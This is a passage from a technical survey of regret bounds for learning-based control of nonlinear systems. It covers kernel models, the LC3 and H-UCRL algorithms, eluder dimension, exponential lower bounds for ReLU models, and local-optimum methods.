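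Liu and Li (2018), in *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?*, proved that feedback can also stabilise the system when f grows exponentially on most of the line, provided f grows more slowly than the fourth power on some fixed fraction of it, however small. Under certainty equivalence with Gaussian noise, the next state is normally distributed around zero, so it has at least a fixed chance of landing where f grows slowly, and eventually it lands there many times in a row. In an example from Liu and Li's 2020 paper, feedback stabilises a system in which two unknown terms grow exponentially on about 98.6% of the line.

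Finally, the theorems require stability from every starting state, and the bad cases involve very large states. On a bounded set of states, the growth rate of f has no such effect. Later work often assumes that a suitable controller exists. In *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Siriya, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the learner a family of controllers, one of which would keep the system within a bounded set if the learner knew the right parameter. They prove that certainty equivalence is stable with a certain probability. Other work limits the energy of the state directly or restarts the system after H steps. Restarting stops the state from growing further, but with b = 5 the state can reach 10¹⁰⁰⁰ even in a five-step episode, so regret bounds for episodes still need a limit on the cost of a single episode.

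## Optimistic bounds for nonlinear dynamics learned in episodes, 2019–2025

Several groups have proved regret bounds of order √N over N episodes for a large class of nonlinear systems that restart every H steps. Their proofs reuse the confidence set and the log-determinant argument from linear control. The new difficulty is limiting how much a wrong prediction at one step can change the cost of the rest of the episode.

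### Kernel models

A kernel model is linear in the unknowns but not in the state:

x' = W⋆φ(x, u) + w.

The learner knows the function φ, which maps a state and an input to a list of features, but does not know the matrix W⋆. For a pendulum, the features might be the angle, its sine, the angular velocity and the torque. If φ(x, u) = (x, u), the model is the linear system of LQR.

There may be infinitely many features. The learner then works with the kernel k(z, z') = φ(z)ᵀφ(z'), which measures how similar the points z = (x, u) and z' are. To keep the problem learnable, the model class includes only dynamics for which each row of W⋆ has norm at most B.

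Regularised least squares on these features is known as Gaussian process regression. After t observations it gives an estimate μ_t(z) of the dynamics f(z) and a standard deviation s_t(z), where

s_t(z)² = k(z, z) − k_t(z)ᵀ(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹k_t(z).

Here σ is the noise level, K_t contains the kernel values between all pairs of past points, and k_t(z) contains those between z and the past points. Apart from a factor of σ, s_t(z) is the uncertainty q_t from linear bandits, so the self-normalised bound still applies. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use it in the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, each of the n components of f satisfies

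|f(z) − μ_t(z)| ≤ √β_t·s_t(z), where √β_t = B + √(log det(I + K_t/σ²) + 2 log(n/δ)),

for all z and all t at once. This confidence band takes the place of the ellipsoid.

The kernel determines how much one observation reduces uncertainty at other points. Suppose a driver does not know how strongly a road pushes the car sideways at each distance x from the centre line, and measures the push once, at 1 metre, with a noise level of 0.1. Under the linear kernel xx', the uncertainty drops to 10% of its original value at every distance. Under the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2), it drops from 1 to 0.10 at 1 metre, 0.14 at 1.1 metres and 0.80 at 2 metres, and hardly changes at 4 metres.

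### Information gain

The information gain γ is the largest expected value of the log-determinant above, over all ways of collecting a given amount of data. The squared uncertainties along a run add up to at most a multiple of γ, so γ has the role that the number of dimensions had in the linear proofs. With p features of bounded size, γ is at most of order p log M after M = NH observations.

With infinitely many features, γ depends on how fast their weights in the kernel decline. After M observations, a learner can distinguish from noise roughly those features whose weight exceeds 1/M, and each of them adds at most about log M to γ. For the squared-exponential kernel, the s-th largest weight falls like exp(−s^(1/d)), where d = n + m is the combined dimension of state and input, so about (log M)^d weights exceed 1/M. The Matérn kernel with smoothness ν allows rougher functions, which have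 roughly ν derivatives. Its weights fall only like s^(−1−2ν/d), so about M^(d/(d+2ν)) of them exceed 1/M.

| Kernel | Information gain, up to constants | When γ√N is sublinear in N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log M | always |
| Squared-exponential | (log M)^(d+1) | always |
| Matérn | M^(d/(d+2ν)) log M | only if ν > d/2 |

The last column matters because the main regret bound for kernel models is of order γ√N, which is sublinear in N only if γ grows more slowly than √N. With six state variables and two inputs, a Matérn kernel meets this condition only if its smoothness is above 4. The squared-exponential kernel always meets it, but (log M)⁹ is larger than M itself until M reaches about 3 × 10¹³, so the guarantee for eight dimensions takes effect only at very large M.

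*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) quotes a single logarithm for the squared-exponential kernel, which is lower than this count gives. For the Matérn kernel, it quotes M raised to an unspecified power between 0 and 1.

### Assuming a smooth value function

In *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Chowdhury and Gopalan applied the optimistic rule to kernel models by assuming that the value function is Lipschitz: moving the state by a distance r changes the expected cost of the rest of the episode by at most L_V·r.

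With this assumption the proof is short. If the optimistic model and the real system start a step from the same point z, their expected next states differ by at most 2√β·s(z), so their expected remaining costs differ by at most 2L_V√β·s(z). Summing over all steps of all episodes and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound of order L_V√(βγNH). Since β is of order γ when γ is large, the bound grows like γ√N.

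The difficulty is that L_V can be large. Curi and colleagues note that it is at least of order H without further assumptions about the system, since a deviation can persist and add cost at every remaining step. If the closed loop can stretch deviations by a factor L per step, L_V can be as large as 1 + L + … + L^(H−1), which is about a million for L = 2 and H = 20. The learner also has to know L_V in advance, because the algorithm searches only among models that are smooth enough. Chowdhury and Gopalan acknowledged that nobody can implement this search.

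### LC3

Kakade and colleagues dropped the assumption about the value function. Their algorithm, Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control (LC3), applies the optimistic rule directly. Before each episode, it fits W to all earlier data by regularised least squares and forms the usual confidence ellipsoid. It then picks the model in the ellipsoid and the controller from a given set that together give the lowest expected episode cost, and runs that controller for H steps.

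The cost function may change from one episode to the next, as long as the learner sees it before choosing a controller.

Let V be a limit on the expected square of an episode's total cost, valid for every controller in the set. Kakade and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

20·√(γ(γ + n + log N + H))·√(V·H·N).

The 2011 theorem for LQR gave no bound on expected regret. A bound is possible here because expected regret is at most √V in an episode whose confidence set excludes the true model, and the probabilities of such exclusions sum to at most ½ over all episodes.

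If each step costs between 0 and 1, V is at most H². With p bounded features and H no larger than p + n, the regret is of order √(p(p + n)H³N), up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on p matches the lower bound for linear bandits. Azar and colleagues' bound for finite systems has H² under the root instead of H³. Kakade and colleagues conjecture that H² is also achievable here under stronger conditions on the moments of the cost.

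The constants are large, as in the earlier bounds. For a linear model with six state variables, two inputs, 20 steps per episode and features about as strong as the noise, the bound falls below the trivial maximum of HN only after about 270 million episodes.

### How noise limits the effect of an error

Suppose the car will incur a further cost of 100 if it is over the edge of the road one second from now, and nothing otherwise. This value function has a jump, so it is not Lipschitz. Without noise, a prediction error of 5 centimetres could change the expected cost from 0 to 100. If gusts instead make the car's next position normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the same error shifts the distribution by 5 centimetres. This changes the probability of any event by at most 4 percentage points, so the expected cost changes by at most 4.

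Kakade and colleagues use a version of this fact that also covers unbounded costs. If g is any non-negative function of the next state, and two models predict next states a distance e apart, the expected values of g differ by at most

min(e/σ, 1)·√E[g²],

where the expectation under the root is for the first model. The proof uses the chi-squared distance between the two normal distributions, which equals exp(e²/σ²) − 1 and is therefore close to (e/σ)² for small errors.

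To apply this to a whole episode, imagine a sequence of runs. In the first run, the optimistic model governs all H steps. In the second, the real system governs the first step and the model governs the rest, and so on until the real system governs every step. Successive runs differ in only one step, and at that step both start from the same state, which the real system has reached. If step h has a prediction error e_h and the remaining cost is at most H, the change from one run to the next is at most H·e_h/σ on average. Adding up the changes gives

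H·Σ e_h/σ ≤ H·√H·√(Σ e_h²/σ²).

The regret bound has H³ under the square root, which is a factor of H^(3/2) = H · √H. The H is the largest possible remaining cost, and the √H comes from spreading the squared errors over H steps. Errors do not compound, because each comparison starts from a state on the real trajectory. The log-determinant argument bounds the sum of the squared errors over all episodes.

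When costs are unbounded, the proof needs another argument, because the limit V applies to the real system, while these comparisons use the remaining cost under the imagined model, which could be far larger. Kakade and colleagues therefore stop the comparison at the first step where the model's expected remaining cost is at least as high as the real one. The model does not underestimate the cost from that step on, so the rest of the episode cannot add to the gap.

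In effect, the noise supplies the smoothness that Chowdhury and Gopalan had assumed. Whatever the dynamics, the expected remaining cost, as a function of the predicted next state, has a slope of at most about H/σ. Less noise raises this limit, so a given prediction error can change the expected cost more, but it also makes the least-squares estimate more accurate. The two effects nearly cancel, so the final bound depends on σ only through a logarithm, although it still becomes infinite when σ = 0.

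### What LC3 takes for granted

LC3 requires restarts from a known state and Gaussian noise whose strength is known and the same in every state. Later work does without restarts but assumes other conditions. LC3's three other assumptions are harder to meet.

The first is that the learner knows the right features. Kakade and colleagues tested the model class in simulation, though with Thompson sampling and an approximate planner instead of the optimistic rule. With 100 to 300 random features, their learner ranked first or second among 11 methods on five standard tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. It ranked seventh on a hopping robot, whose dynamics change abruptly when its foot touches the ground, and adding more random features did not help much. Another task required a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. The learner made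 no progress with random features, but it succeeded within 10 attempts when its features were the predictions of six physics simulators, each set to different guessed values for the ball's properties.

The second assumption is the limit V on the squared cost of an episode. V is finite for a very wide range of systems, but it can be enormous. Guo's system with an unknown multiple of x⁵ has a finite V in any episode of fixed length if the controllers are linear. But if the system starts from zero with noise of variance 1, θ = 1 and no control, √V is at least 10²⁸³ over five steps. V can also be enormous for linear systems. If the set of controllers for the car with a = b = 1 includes the gain 3.08, which makes the car swing ever more widely, √V is about 9 × 10¹² over 20 steps, although the best gain gives a cost of only about 30.

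A second theorem reduces the bound's dependence on √V by assuming that, for every controller, the root mean square of an episode's cost is at most α times its mean. This holds for LQR with α² = 3. The term that grows like √N is then proportional to the cost of the best controller, and √V appears only in a term that grows like a power of γ, though that term would still dominate over a short run.

The third assumption is the planning oracle. To show that the optimistic search is NP-hard, Kakade and colleagues cite Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), who studied linear bandits, which correspond to episodes of a single step. There the lowest cost that the ellipsoid allows for an action X is

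Xᵀθ̂ − √β·√(XᵀV_t⁻¹X).

This is a concave function of X, so if the permitted actions form a box, the minimum lies at one of its corners. Many corners can be local minima, and a box with 50 dimensions has about 10¹⁵ corners. Nonlinear dynamics and longer episodes make the search even harder.

### H-UCRL and imagined controls

Curi and colleagues rewrote the optimistic search so that ordinary planning software can attempt it. Any model inside the confidence band has the form

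x' = μ(z) + √β·s(z)·η(z) + w,

where η(z) has one entry between −1 and 1 for each state variable. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, treats η as a second set of controls that costs nothing to use. At a point where the driver's prediction is uncertain by 30 centimetres, for example, the planner may shift the car by up to 30 centimetres in whichever direction helps. It plans with both sets of controls, but the real system receives only the real input u. They call η "hallucinated" controls. Abeille and Lazaric's extra input for LQR is the same device.

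The new planning problem has n + m inputs instead of m and no explicit search over models. It is still non-convex in general, so the available planners solve it only approximately, and the regret theorem assumes an exact solution. The theorem also requires the real dynamics, the uncertainty s, the controllers and the rewards to be Lipschitz. The noise need not be Gaussian. With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

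(√β_N·L_s)^H·√(N·H³·I_N),

where L_s is the Lipschitz constant of s, and I_N is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over N episodes. For kernel models I_N is at most of order nHγ. The first factor is exponential in the length of the episode.

### Where the exponential factor comes from

The proof compares two trajectories, one of the real system and one of the optimistic model. Both use the same controller, start from the same state and receive the same noise. Let x_h and x̃_h be their states at step h, and e_h the distance between them. With the controller fixed, the next states without noise are f(x_h) and f̃(x̃_h), so

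e_{h+1} ≤ |f(x_h) − f(x̃_h)| + |f(x̃_h) − f̃(x̃_h)| ≤ L·e_h + 2√β·s(x̃_h),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real closed loop. The last term contains the uncertainty at the imagined state x̃_h, but the learner collects data only at the real state x_h. Since s(x̃_h) is at most s(x_h) + L_s·e_h, the inequality becomes

e_{h+1} ≤ (L + 2√β·L_s)·e_h + 2√β·s(x_h).

Each step adds a new error and multiplies the old ones by G = L + 2√β·L_s. If every step adds an error of one micrometre, then after 20 steps the trajectories are at most 2 micrometres apart for G = 0.5, 20 micrometres for G = 1, and about 1.05 metres for G = 2.

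For H = 20, a per-step factor of 2 therefore contributes 2²⁰, or about a million, whereas the LC3 bound for capped costs contains H^(3/2), or about 89. G can be large even when the closed loop is stable, because it also includes the slope of the uncertainty, L_s. For the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, the available upper bound on L_s is 1. Using that bound with √β = 3 makes G at least 6, and 6²⁰ is about 4 × 10¹⁵.

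Curi and colleagues show that searching only among models as smooth as the real system, as Chowdhury and Gopalan did, removes the L_s term from G. But the factor L^H remains, and the planner can no longer choose η freely at each state.

The factor grows with more data because √β increases with the information gain γ. The full bound contains γ to the power (H + 1)/2, where H is the number of steps per episode. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, the bound is sublinear in the number of episodes N only if the smoothness ν exceeds dH/2, which is 80 for 20 steps and eight dimensions. Even if γ grew only like log N and every constant were 1, the bound for 20 steps would fall below N only after more than 10⁴¹ episodes.

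The size of LC3's real advantage depends on the cost function. Prajapat and colleagues point out that in LQR a moderate V requires stabilising controllers. This corresponds to L below 1, where their own analysis is also polynomial in H, although it too has an exponential factor when L is above 1. With quadratic costs, LC3 therefore moves some of the exponential growth into V. With capped costs, V is at most H² even for an unstable system, and only the argument from Gaussian noise avoids the exponential factor.

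### Experiments with a price on action

Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL in simulation against a greedy method and an approximate form of Thompson sampling. The greedy method maximises the expected reward averaged over the learner's uncertainty, much like certainty equivalence. All three methods mostly used ensembles of five neural networks as their models. Curi and colleagues varied the penalty on control effort, because exploring through random movement lowers the reward when effort is penalised.

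In the first task, the learner has to swing up a pendulum that starts hanging straight down. It earns a reward only when the pendulum is near the top, so small movements incur a penalty and earn no reward.

| Action penalty | Greedy | Thompson sampling | H-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.1 | succeeds in some runs | mostly fails | succeeds |
| 0.2 | fails | fails | succeeds |

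At a penalty of 0.2, the greedy learner leaves the pendulum hanging because, averaged over all the models it considers possible, the penalty for a swing-up attempt exceeds the likely reward. H-UCRL plans with the most favourable of these models, under which the attempt succeeds, so it tries and collects the data it needs. The same happened with a pole on a moving cart. At the same penalty, H-UCRL found the swing-up after five episodes, while Thompson sampling found it in only one run, after 35 episodes.

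On a seven-joint robot arm, all the methods did equally well at reaching for a target and pushing an object when the costs were quadratic, which fits the finding that certainty equivalence is enough for LQR. When the arm earned a reward only close to the target, H-UCRL did better, especially at higher penalties. On the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six inputs, H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of 1, it performed far better by the end, and the other two methods settled on poor ways of moving.

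The failure of Thompson sampling is surprising, because it also explores. Larger ensembles did not solve the problem. At a penalty of 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each found the swing-up in only one run out of five. Curi and colleagues attribute this to Thompson sampling following one network for a whole episode, when there may be no network that is favourable at every step. H-UCRL can choose a favourable prediction at each step. To match a free choice among five networks at each of H steps, Thompson sampling would need an ensemble of 5^H members.

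These results support optimism for exploration, but they do not test the regret bound, because neural networks do not generally come with valid confidence bands and the planners were approximate. A pendulum episode lasted 400 steps, over which a per-step factor of 2 would compound to about 10¹²⁰.

### A lower bound for kernel dynamics

Prajapat and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every algorithm for kernel dynamics. It concerns the number of observations needed to find a controller whose expected reward is within ε of the best, with a fixed probability of success. For small ε, this number is at least of order

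- (σ²/ε²)·(log(B/ε))^(n/2) for the squared-exponential kernel,
- (σ²/ε²)·(B/ε)^(n/ν) for the Matérn kernel.

The lower bound comes from an episode with only one step, in which the next state is f(u) plus noise and the reward is the state itself. The learner then only has to find the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem for which Scarlett and colleagues had proved lower bounds in 2017. The result therefore measures how hard it is to learn f, but does not show how regret must depend on H, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor in H-UCRL's bound is avoidable without Gaussian noise.

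For the squared-exponential kernel, the lower bound is fairly close to what algorithms achieve. Prajapat and colleagues' own method, which needs no restarts, uses at most about (1/ε²)(log(1/ε))^(2n) observations, which differs from the lower bound only in the power of the logarithm. This difference still matters in practice. For n = 6, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 100 in the lower bound and 90 million in the upper bound.

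Rougher functions are much harder to learn. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and n = 6, halving ε requires at least 21 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for a model with a fixed number of features. Regret on such a one-step problem must therefore grow at least like N^0.77. LC3's bound for the same case grows like N^1.05, which is faster than linear, so it provides no guarantee.

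## Model classes for which optimism needs exponentially many trials, 2013–2023

Kernel models are linear in their unknown parameters, so a single observation can rule out many candidate models at once. Neural networks lack this linearity, and even with a single unit, so many of them can fit the same data that an optimistic learner may have to rule them out almost one by one. The eluder dimension measures how many observations this can take.

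### Eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper, *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, compares the learner's problem to that of reporters questioning an evasive politician. Each time she speaks, she must tell them something that does not follow from what she has already said. In this analogy, the eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before her position is clear.

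For a model class, the statements are observations. Let z be a point at which the learner can observe the system, such as a pair of state and input. The point z is ε-independent of earlier points z₁, …, z_k if the class contains two models f and g with

√(Σ |f(z_i) − g(z_i)|²) ≤ ε but |f(z) − g(z)| > ε.

A point z is ε′-independent of earlier points if two models in the class nearly agree at all of those points but differ by more than ε′ at z. The earlier data then do not determine what happens at z. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is ε′-independent of the points before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

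Suppose a commuter has n roads to choose from and knows that at most one of them is a shortcut. Each road that turns out to be slow rules out only itself, so the eluder dimension is n. Predicting whether a randomly chosen road is the shortcut is much easier than finding the shortcut, because always answering "no" requires no data and is wrong with probability at most 1/n. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard prediction is, equals 1 for every n.

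In a linear model, few positions can be independent of the earlier ones. Suppose the road pushes the car sideways by θx, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the position x is at most 1 metre. If two values of θ differ by δ, their predictions at x differ by δ|x|. A new position is therefore independent of the earlier ones only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares, so that sum at least doubles with every new position. At a scale of 1 centimetre, the longest sequence has 17 positions, from just above 0.5 centimetres to about 91 centimetres. Halving the scale adds only two more.

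With d unknown parameters, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/ε). Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, prove the upper bound with the log-determinant argument from linear bandits, in which each independent point multiplies det V by at least a fixed factor. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove a lower bound of the same order. For dynamics with n state variables and p features, Osband and Van Roy's upper bound is, up to logarithmic factors, of order np, the number of unknown matrix entries.

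### From eluder dimension to regret

A regret proof can use the eluder dimension, which applies to any model class, in place of the log-determinant argument. The learner keeps all models whose squared distance from the least-squares fit, summed over past points, is at most β. The width at a point z is the largest disagreement between two of these models at z. Bounding the regret requires showing that the learner cannot keep visiting points with a large width.

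Suppose that the width at z exceeds ε. Then two models in the set differ by more than ε at z, although their squared differences over all past points add up to at most 4β. If z depends on K separate groups of past points, the two models must differ by more than ε on each group, so K is less than 4β/ε². Now sort the points with large widths into groups, adding each new point to a group of which it is independent. No group can hold more points than the eluder dimension d_E, so a long list needs many groups, and eventually some point depends on too many of them. With episodes of H steps, the number of steps with a width above ε is therefore at most

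(4β/ε² + H)·d_E.

The H appears because the learner updates its models only between episodes. The widths over N episodes sum to order √(β·d_E·NH).

Osband and Van Roy turn this into a bound on expected regret. Leaving out logarithms and a similar term for unknown rewards, it is of order

K·σ·√(d_K·d_E·NH).

Here σ is the noise level, and K bounds how much the expected future reward can change when the mean of the next state moves by one unit. The Kolmogorov dimension d_K measures how quickly the number of distinguishable models grows as the scale shrinks. For linear models, it roughly equals the number of parameters.

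They prove the bound for Thompson sampling, averaged over a prior distribution of systems. They outline an optimistic version with similar guarantees, but note that its search over models would generally be intractable even if the learner could plan for any single model. As with H-UCRL, K can be very large in an unstable system. Their bound for linear-quadratic control avoids this by moving any state outside a ball of fixed radius back into it. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, also bound regret in terms of the eluder dimension. Their learner fits its model to the values of the next states rather than to the states themselves.

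### One unit of a neural network

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes

f(a) = max(0, θᵀa + b).

A single ReLU neuron with d inputs and a bias has d + 1 unknown parameters, one more than a linear model. Its output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Li and colleagues, and independently Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its eluder dimension grows exponentially with d.

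To see why, let the action a be a direction, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and let the reward be

max(0, θᵀa − 0.9),

where the unknown θ also has length 1. The reward is zero unless a lies within about 26 degrees of θ, and it peaks at 0.1 when a = θ. In three dimensions this is like searching the sky for a transmitter with a dish that picks up nothing unless it points within 26 degrees of the source. The directions that earn a reward form a cap on the sphere. Everywhere else the reward is flat, so a failed trial gives no hint of where the cap is.

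| Dimension d | Caps needed to cover all directions, at least | Trials needed for an even chance of finding the right cap, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 2,100 | 1,060 |
| 20 | 72 million | 36 million |
| 50 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The second column is one divided by the share of the sphere that a cap occupies. Each extra dimension multiplies this value by about 2.3. The third column assumes that θ is equally likely to point in any direction. While every reward is zero, the learner in effect works through a fixed list of directions, each of which tests a single cap.

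The same construction gives a lower bound on the eluder dimension. Suppose we choose directions one at a time, each outside the caps around those already chosen. For each chosen direction u, the model whose cap is centred on u and the model that is zero everywhere agree at all the other chosen directions but differ by 0.1 at u. The values at earlier directions therefore do not determine the value at the next one, and the list can continue until the caps cover the sphere. For d = 8, the eluder dimension at any scale below 0.1 is at least 2,100.

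The growth is exponential in d in every version, but the published exponents differ. For caps of height ε, Li and colleagues' bound grows like (1/ε)^(d/2) and Dong and colleagues' like (1/ε)^(d−1). Dong and colleagues pack the directions more closely than caps of that height allow. A cap of height ε has a radius of about √(2ε), so counting such caps gives an exponent of (d − 1)/2.

The flat part of the ReLU causes the problem. Osband and Van Roy had shown that applying a strictly increasing function to a linear model multiplies its eluder dimension by at most about r², where r is the ratio of the function's steepest slope to its shallowest. For a ReLU the shallowest slope is zero, so r is infinite. Giving the flat side a small slope makes r finite, but a network with a second layer can combine a few of these "leaky" units into an ordinary ReLU.

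### Is optimism to blame?

A large eluder dimension makes an upper bound on regret useless, but it does not prove that learning is slow. Dong and colleagues therefore prove two further results.

First, every algorithm needs exponentially many trials to find the global optimum in the worst case. The cap example shows this, since the counts in the table apply to any learner, optimistic or not, even though the rewards contain no noise. The example is also a control problem with one-step episodes, where the next state is f(a) and the reward is that state.

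The second result concerns optimism alone. Dong and colleagues add a cap to a linear reward:

(1/64)·θ₁ᵀa + α·max(0, θ₂ᵀa − 31/32).

The learner knows only that α lies between 0 and 1. The true value is 0, so the reward is linear and the best action is a = θ₁, with a reward of 1/64. But for any untested direction θ₂ orthogonal to θ₁, α = 1 is still consistent with the data, and under that model the reward would be 1/32, twice the true optimum. An optimistic learner therefore tries θ₂ instead of settling on θ₁, receives no reward, and moves on to the next untested direction.

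Each trial rules out only the caps centred within about 14 degrees of the chosen direction. Before the learner settles on θ₁, its trials must cover at least half the sphere, which takes at least 58,000 trials for d = 8 and 1.7 trillion for d = 20. A learner that knew the reward was linear would need only d trials to find θ₁.

A learner that must find the global optimum for every model in the class has to search the caps too, because it cannot distinguish α = 0 from α = 1 until it tests the right cap. Stopping early at θ₁ is better if the reward is linear, but otherwise the learner misses the higher reward. Optimism is therefore wasteful only if one considers hidden caps unlikely or would accept a weaker goal.

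Dong and colleagues add that practitioners of deep reinforcement learning have not found optimism useful, partly because an optimistic neural network can predict enormous rewards. H-UCRL's success in Curi and colleagues' experiments suggests that optimism can help, but H-UCRL was optimistic only within the spread of its fitted networks' predictions. The optimistic learner in the theorem considers every network that fits the data, including those that predict a reward where the data give no evidence of one.

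### Settling for a local optimum

Dong and colleagues' algorithm, ViOlin, searches for an approximate local optimum, an action at which the reward's slope is close to zero and its upward curvature is small. No small change to such an action can improve the reward by much. Local regret compares each reward with that of the worst action that meets these two conditions.

ViOlin does not use optimism. In each round, an online learning method picks a probability distribution over models based on past data, and ViOlin takes the action with the highest predicted reward, averaged over that distribution. Ordinary certainty equivalence, which also takes the action with the highest predicted reward, can get stuck, so ViOlin also trains its models to predict the slope and curvature of the reward at the previous action. It measures both by trying actions very close together, which works because the rewards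 contain no noise.

These extra predictions help the learner keep improving its reward. If the models correctly predict a nonzero slope at the last action, they also predict that some nearby action is better. The action with the highest predicted reward must have a predicted reward at least as high as that nearby action's, and if this prediction is also accurate, the real reward rises. With a slope of at least 0.1 and a curvature of at most 1, each accurate round raises the reward by at least 0.0025. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, there can be at most 400 such rounds in a row.

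The local regret over N trials is of order √(N·R_N)/ε², where ε is the tolerance for the slope and R_N is the sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models' errors can match random signs that arrive one at a time. R_N typically grows like √N, which gives a local regret of order N^(3/4). For two-layer networks of bounded size, R_N depends only weakly on the dimension, whereas the eluder dimension grows exponentially with it. The optimistic proof requires every model that fits the data to be accurate on untried actions, while ViOlin requires its models to be accurate only on the actions it takes.

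A version for control problems has the same rate, but requires deterministic dynamics and rewards. The controllers must be randomised, because a small change in a deterministic controller's parameters can have an effect that grows exponentially with H. The values of states, and their first two derivatives with respect to the controller's parameters, must also vary smoothly with the state. With noise, the rate would no longer be independent of dimension. Dong and colleagues show that with noisy rewards and only d candidate models, all linear, any algorithm needs on the order of d trials to find even a local optimum.

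The value of a local optimum depends on the task. When the reward is a concave function of the action, every local optimum is global. Dong and colleagues obtain a global regret of order N^(7/8) for one such family of two-layer networks, and N^(15/16) for linear rewards with a finite list of models. At the second rate, halving the average regret takes 65,536 times as many trials. In the cap example, every action outside the cap and its edge is a local optimum, so the learner can have zero local regret and never receive any reward. The greedy learner's failure to swing up the pendulum in Curi and colleagues' experiments would also be compatible with a guarantee of local optimality.

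### Learning only what the controller needs

Learning only part of the model can also reduce the number of trials. For nonlinear systems with known features and unknown coefficients, Mania, Jordan and Recht showed in 2020 how to plan trajectories to estimate all the coefficients. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) focuses exploration on the coefficients that matter for the controller.

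As in LQR, a small model error raises the cost of the resulting controller roughly in proportion to the square of the error. But an error in one coefficient may raise the cost much more than the same error in another, and some errors don't raise it at all. Wagenmaker and colleagues weight errors by their effect on the cost and plan the exploration to make the weighted total small. They prove that the final controller improves at close to the best possible rate for the given system. The guarantee covers the quality of that controller but not the cost incurred while exploring.

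In one example, nine coefficients belong to features that are inactive under the best controller, while a tenth changes the dynamics at the goal and is critical. If each trial reveals one of these coefficients, with equal noise, a learner that divides its trials equally has ten times the variance in the critical coefficient of one that concentrates on it. In simulation, neither random inputs nor planned exploration of all the coefficients led to a good controller, while the directed method easily found one that was close to optimal.

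Random inputs are enough in LQR, but in a nonlinear system they may almost never reach the only region where a feature is active. The directed method does not overcome the exponential lower bounds, because it assumes known features and its model class therefore has a moderate eluder dimension. The cap example does not satisfy this assumption, since the location of the cap is unknown.

### Between linear models and neural networks

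Some classes far from linear still have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of parities, where the input is a list of d signs and the output is the product of the signs in an unknown subset. Expressing this class as an increasing function of a linear model takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, or 1,023 for d = 20, but its eluder dimension is at most d. Parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so earlier observations determine the output for a new input unless that input is linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most d times.

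Logistic models are closer to the ReLU. They apply the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to a linear score s, for instance to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. The curve is never flat, but at s = −S its slope is only about e^(−S). Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the eluder dimension of this class, measured on the models' excess prediction loss, can grow exponentially in the smaller of S and d − 1. The constant in their exponent is 1/4300, so the exponential factor reaches 2 only when both S and d are close to 3,000, and the result is therefore of little use for models of ordinary size.

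Their remedy is to count only surprises among models that predict almost as well as the true one. This localised eluder dimension is of order d, up to logarithms, because models so close to the truth have similar slopes at any given action. An optimistic learner then has regret of order √(N·c⋆) times factors polynomial in d and S, where c⋆ is the average cost of the best action. The factor e^S appears only in a separate term that grows like a power of log N. This term builds up mostly at the start, while the learner is still ruling out models far from the truth. For S = 10 the factor is about 22,000, small enough for the √N term to overtake it in a long run, but for S = 50 it is about 5 × 10²¹. Bakhtiari and colleagues extend the method to episodes with bounded total cost.

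### Hidden caps in physical systems

The lower bounds hold for the worst model in a class, which may be very different from a real machine. In the cap example, a trial outside the cap yields only a single zero. A robot measures its positions and velocities at every step, and much of its motion follows from mechanics with a few unknown quantities, such as masses and friction coefficients. The robot can learn these quantities from almost any trial.

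Contact is the exception, because the contact force has the shape of a ReLU. The ground exerts no force on a foot until the foot touches it, and then the force rises with the depth of the contact. But the number of trials is exponential only in the number of quantities that must be right at the same time. Finding a surface in three-dimensional space takes few trials, as the first row of the table suggests. A grasp that works only when twenty joint angles are right together could require too many trials for a learner without other information.

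Kakade and colleagues' simulated arm and hand learned to pick up a ball only with features from physics simulators, which illustrates the value of such information. The simulators already contained the mechanics of contact, so the learner only had to work out how to combine their predictions.

The lower bounds rule out any efficient guarantee of global optimality that assumes only that a neural network of bounded size can describe the dynamics, but they do not predict failure on any particular robot. Proving such a guarantee for a real machine requires a narrower class of models that excludes hidden caps or gives the learner some indication of where to look for them.

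## Nonlinear learning on one trajectory without resets, 2020–2026

LC3 and H-UCRL restart the system every H steps, but a real car or robot can rarely be restarted unless someone moves it back. The proofs also rely heavily on restarts, which limit how far a deviation can grow. Suppose a bad controller lets a deviation grow by 10% per step. In an episode of 20 steps, the deviation grows less than sevenfold. On one unbroken trajectory, 100 steps multiply it by about 14,000, and the next controller has to start from that state.

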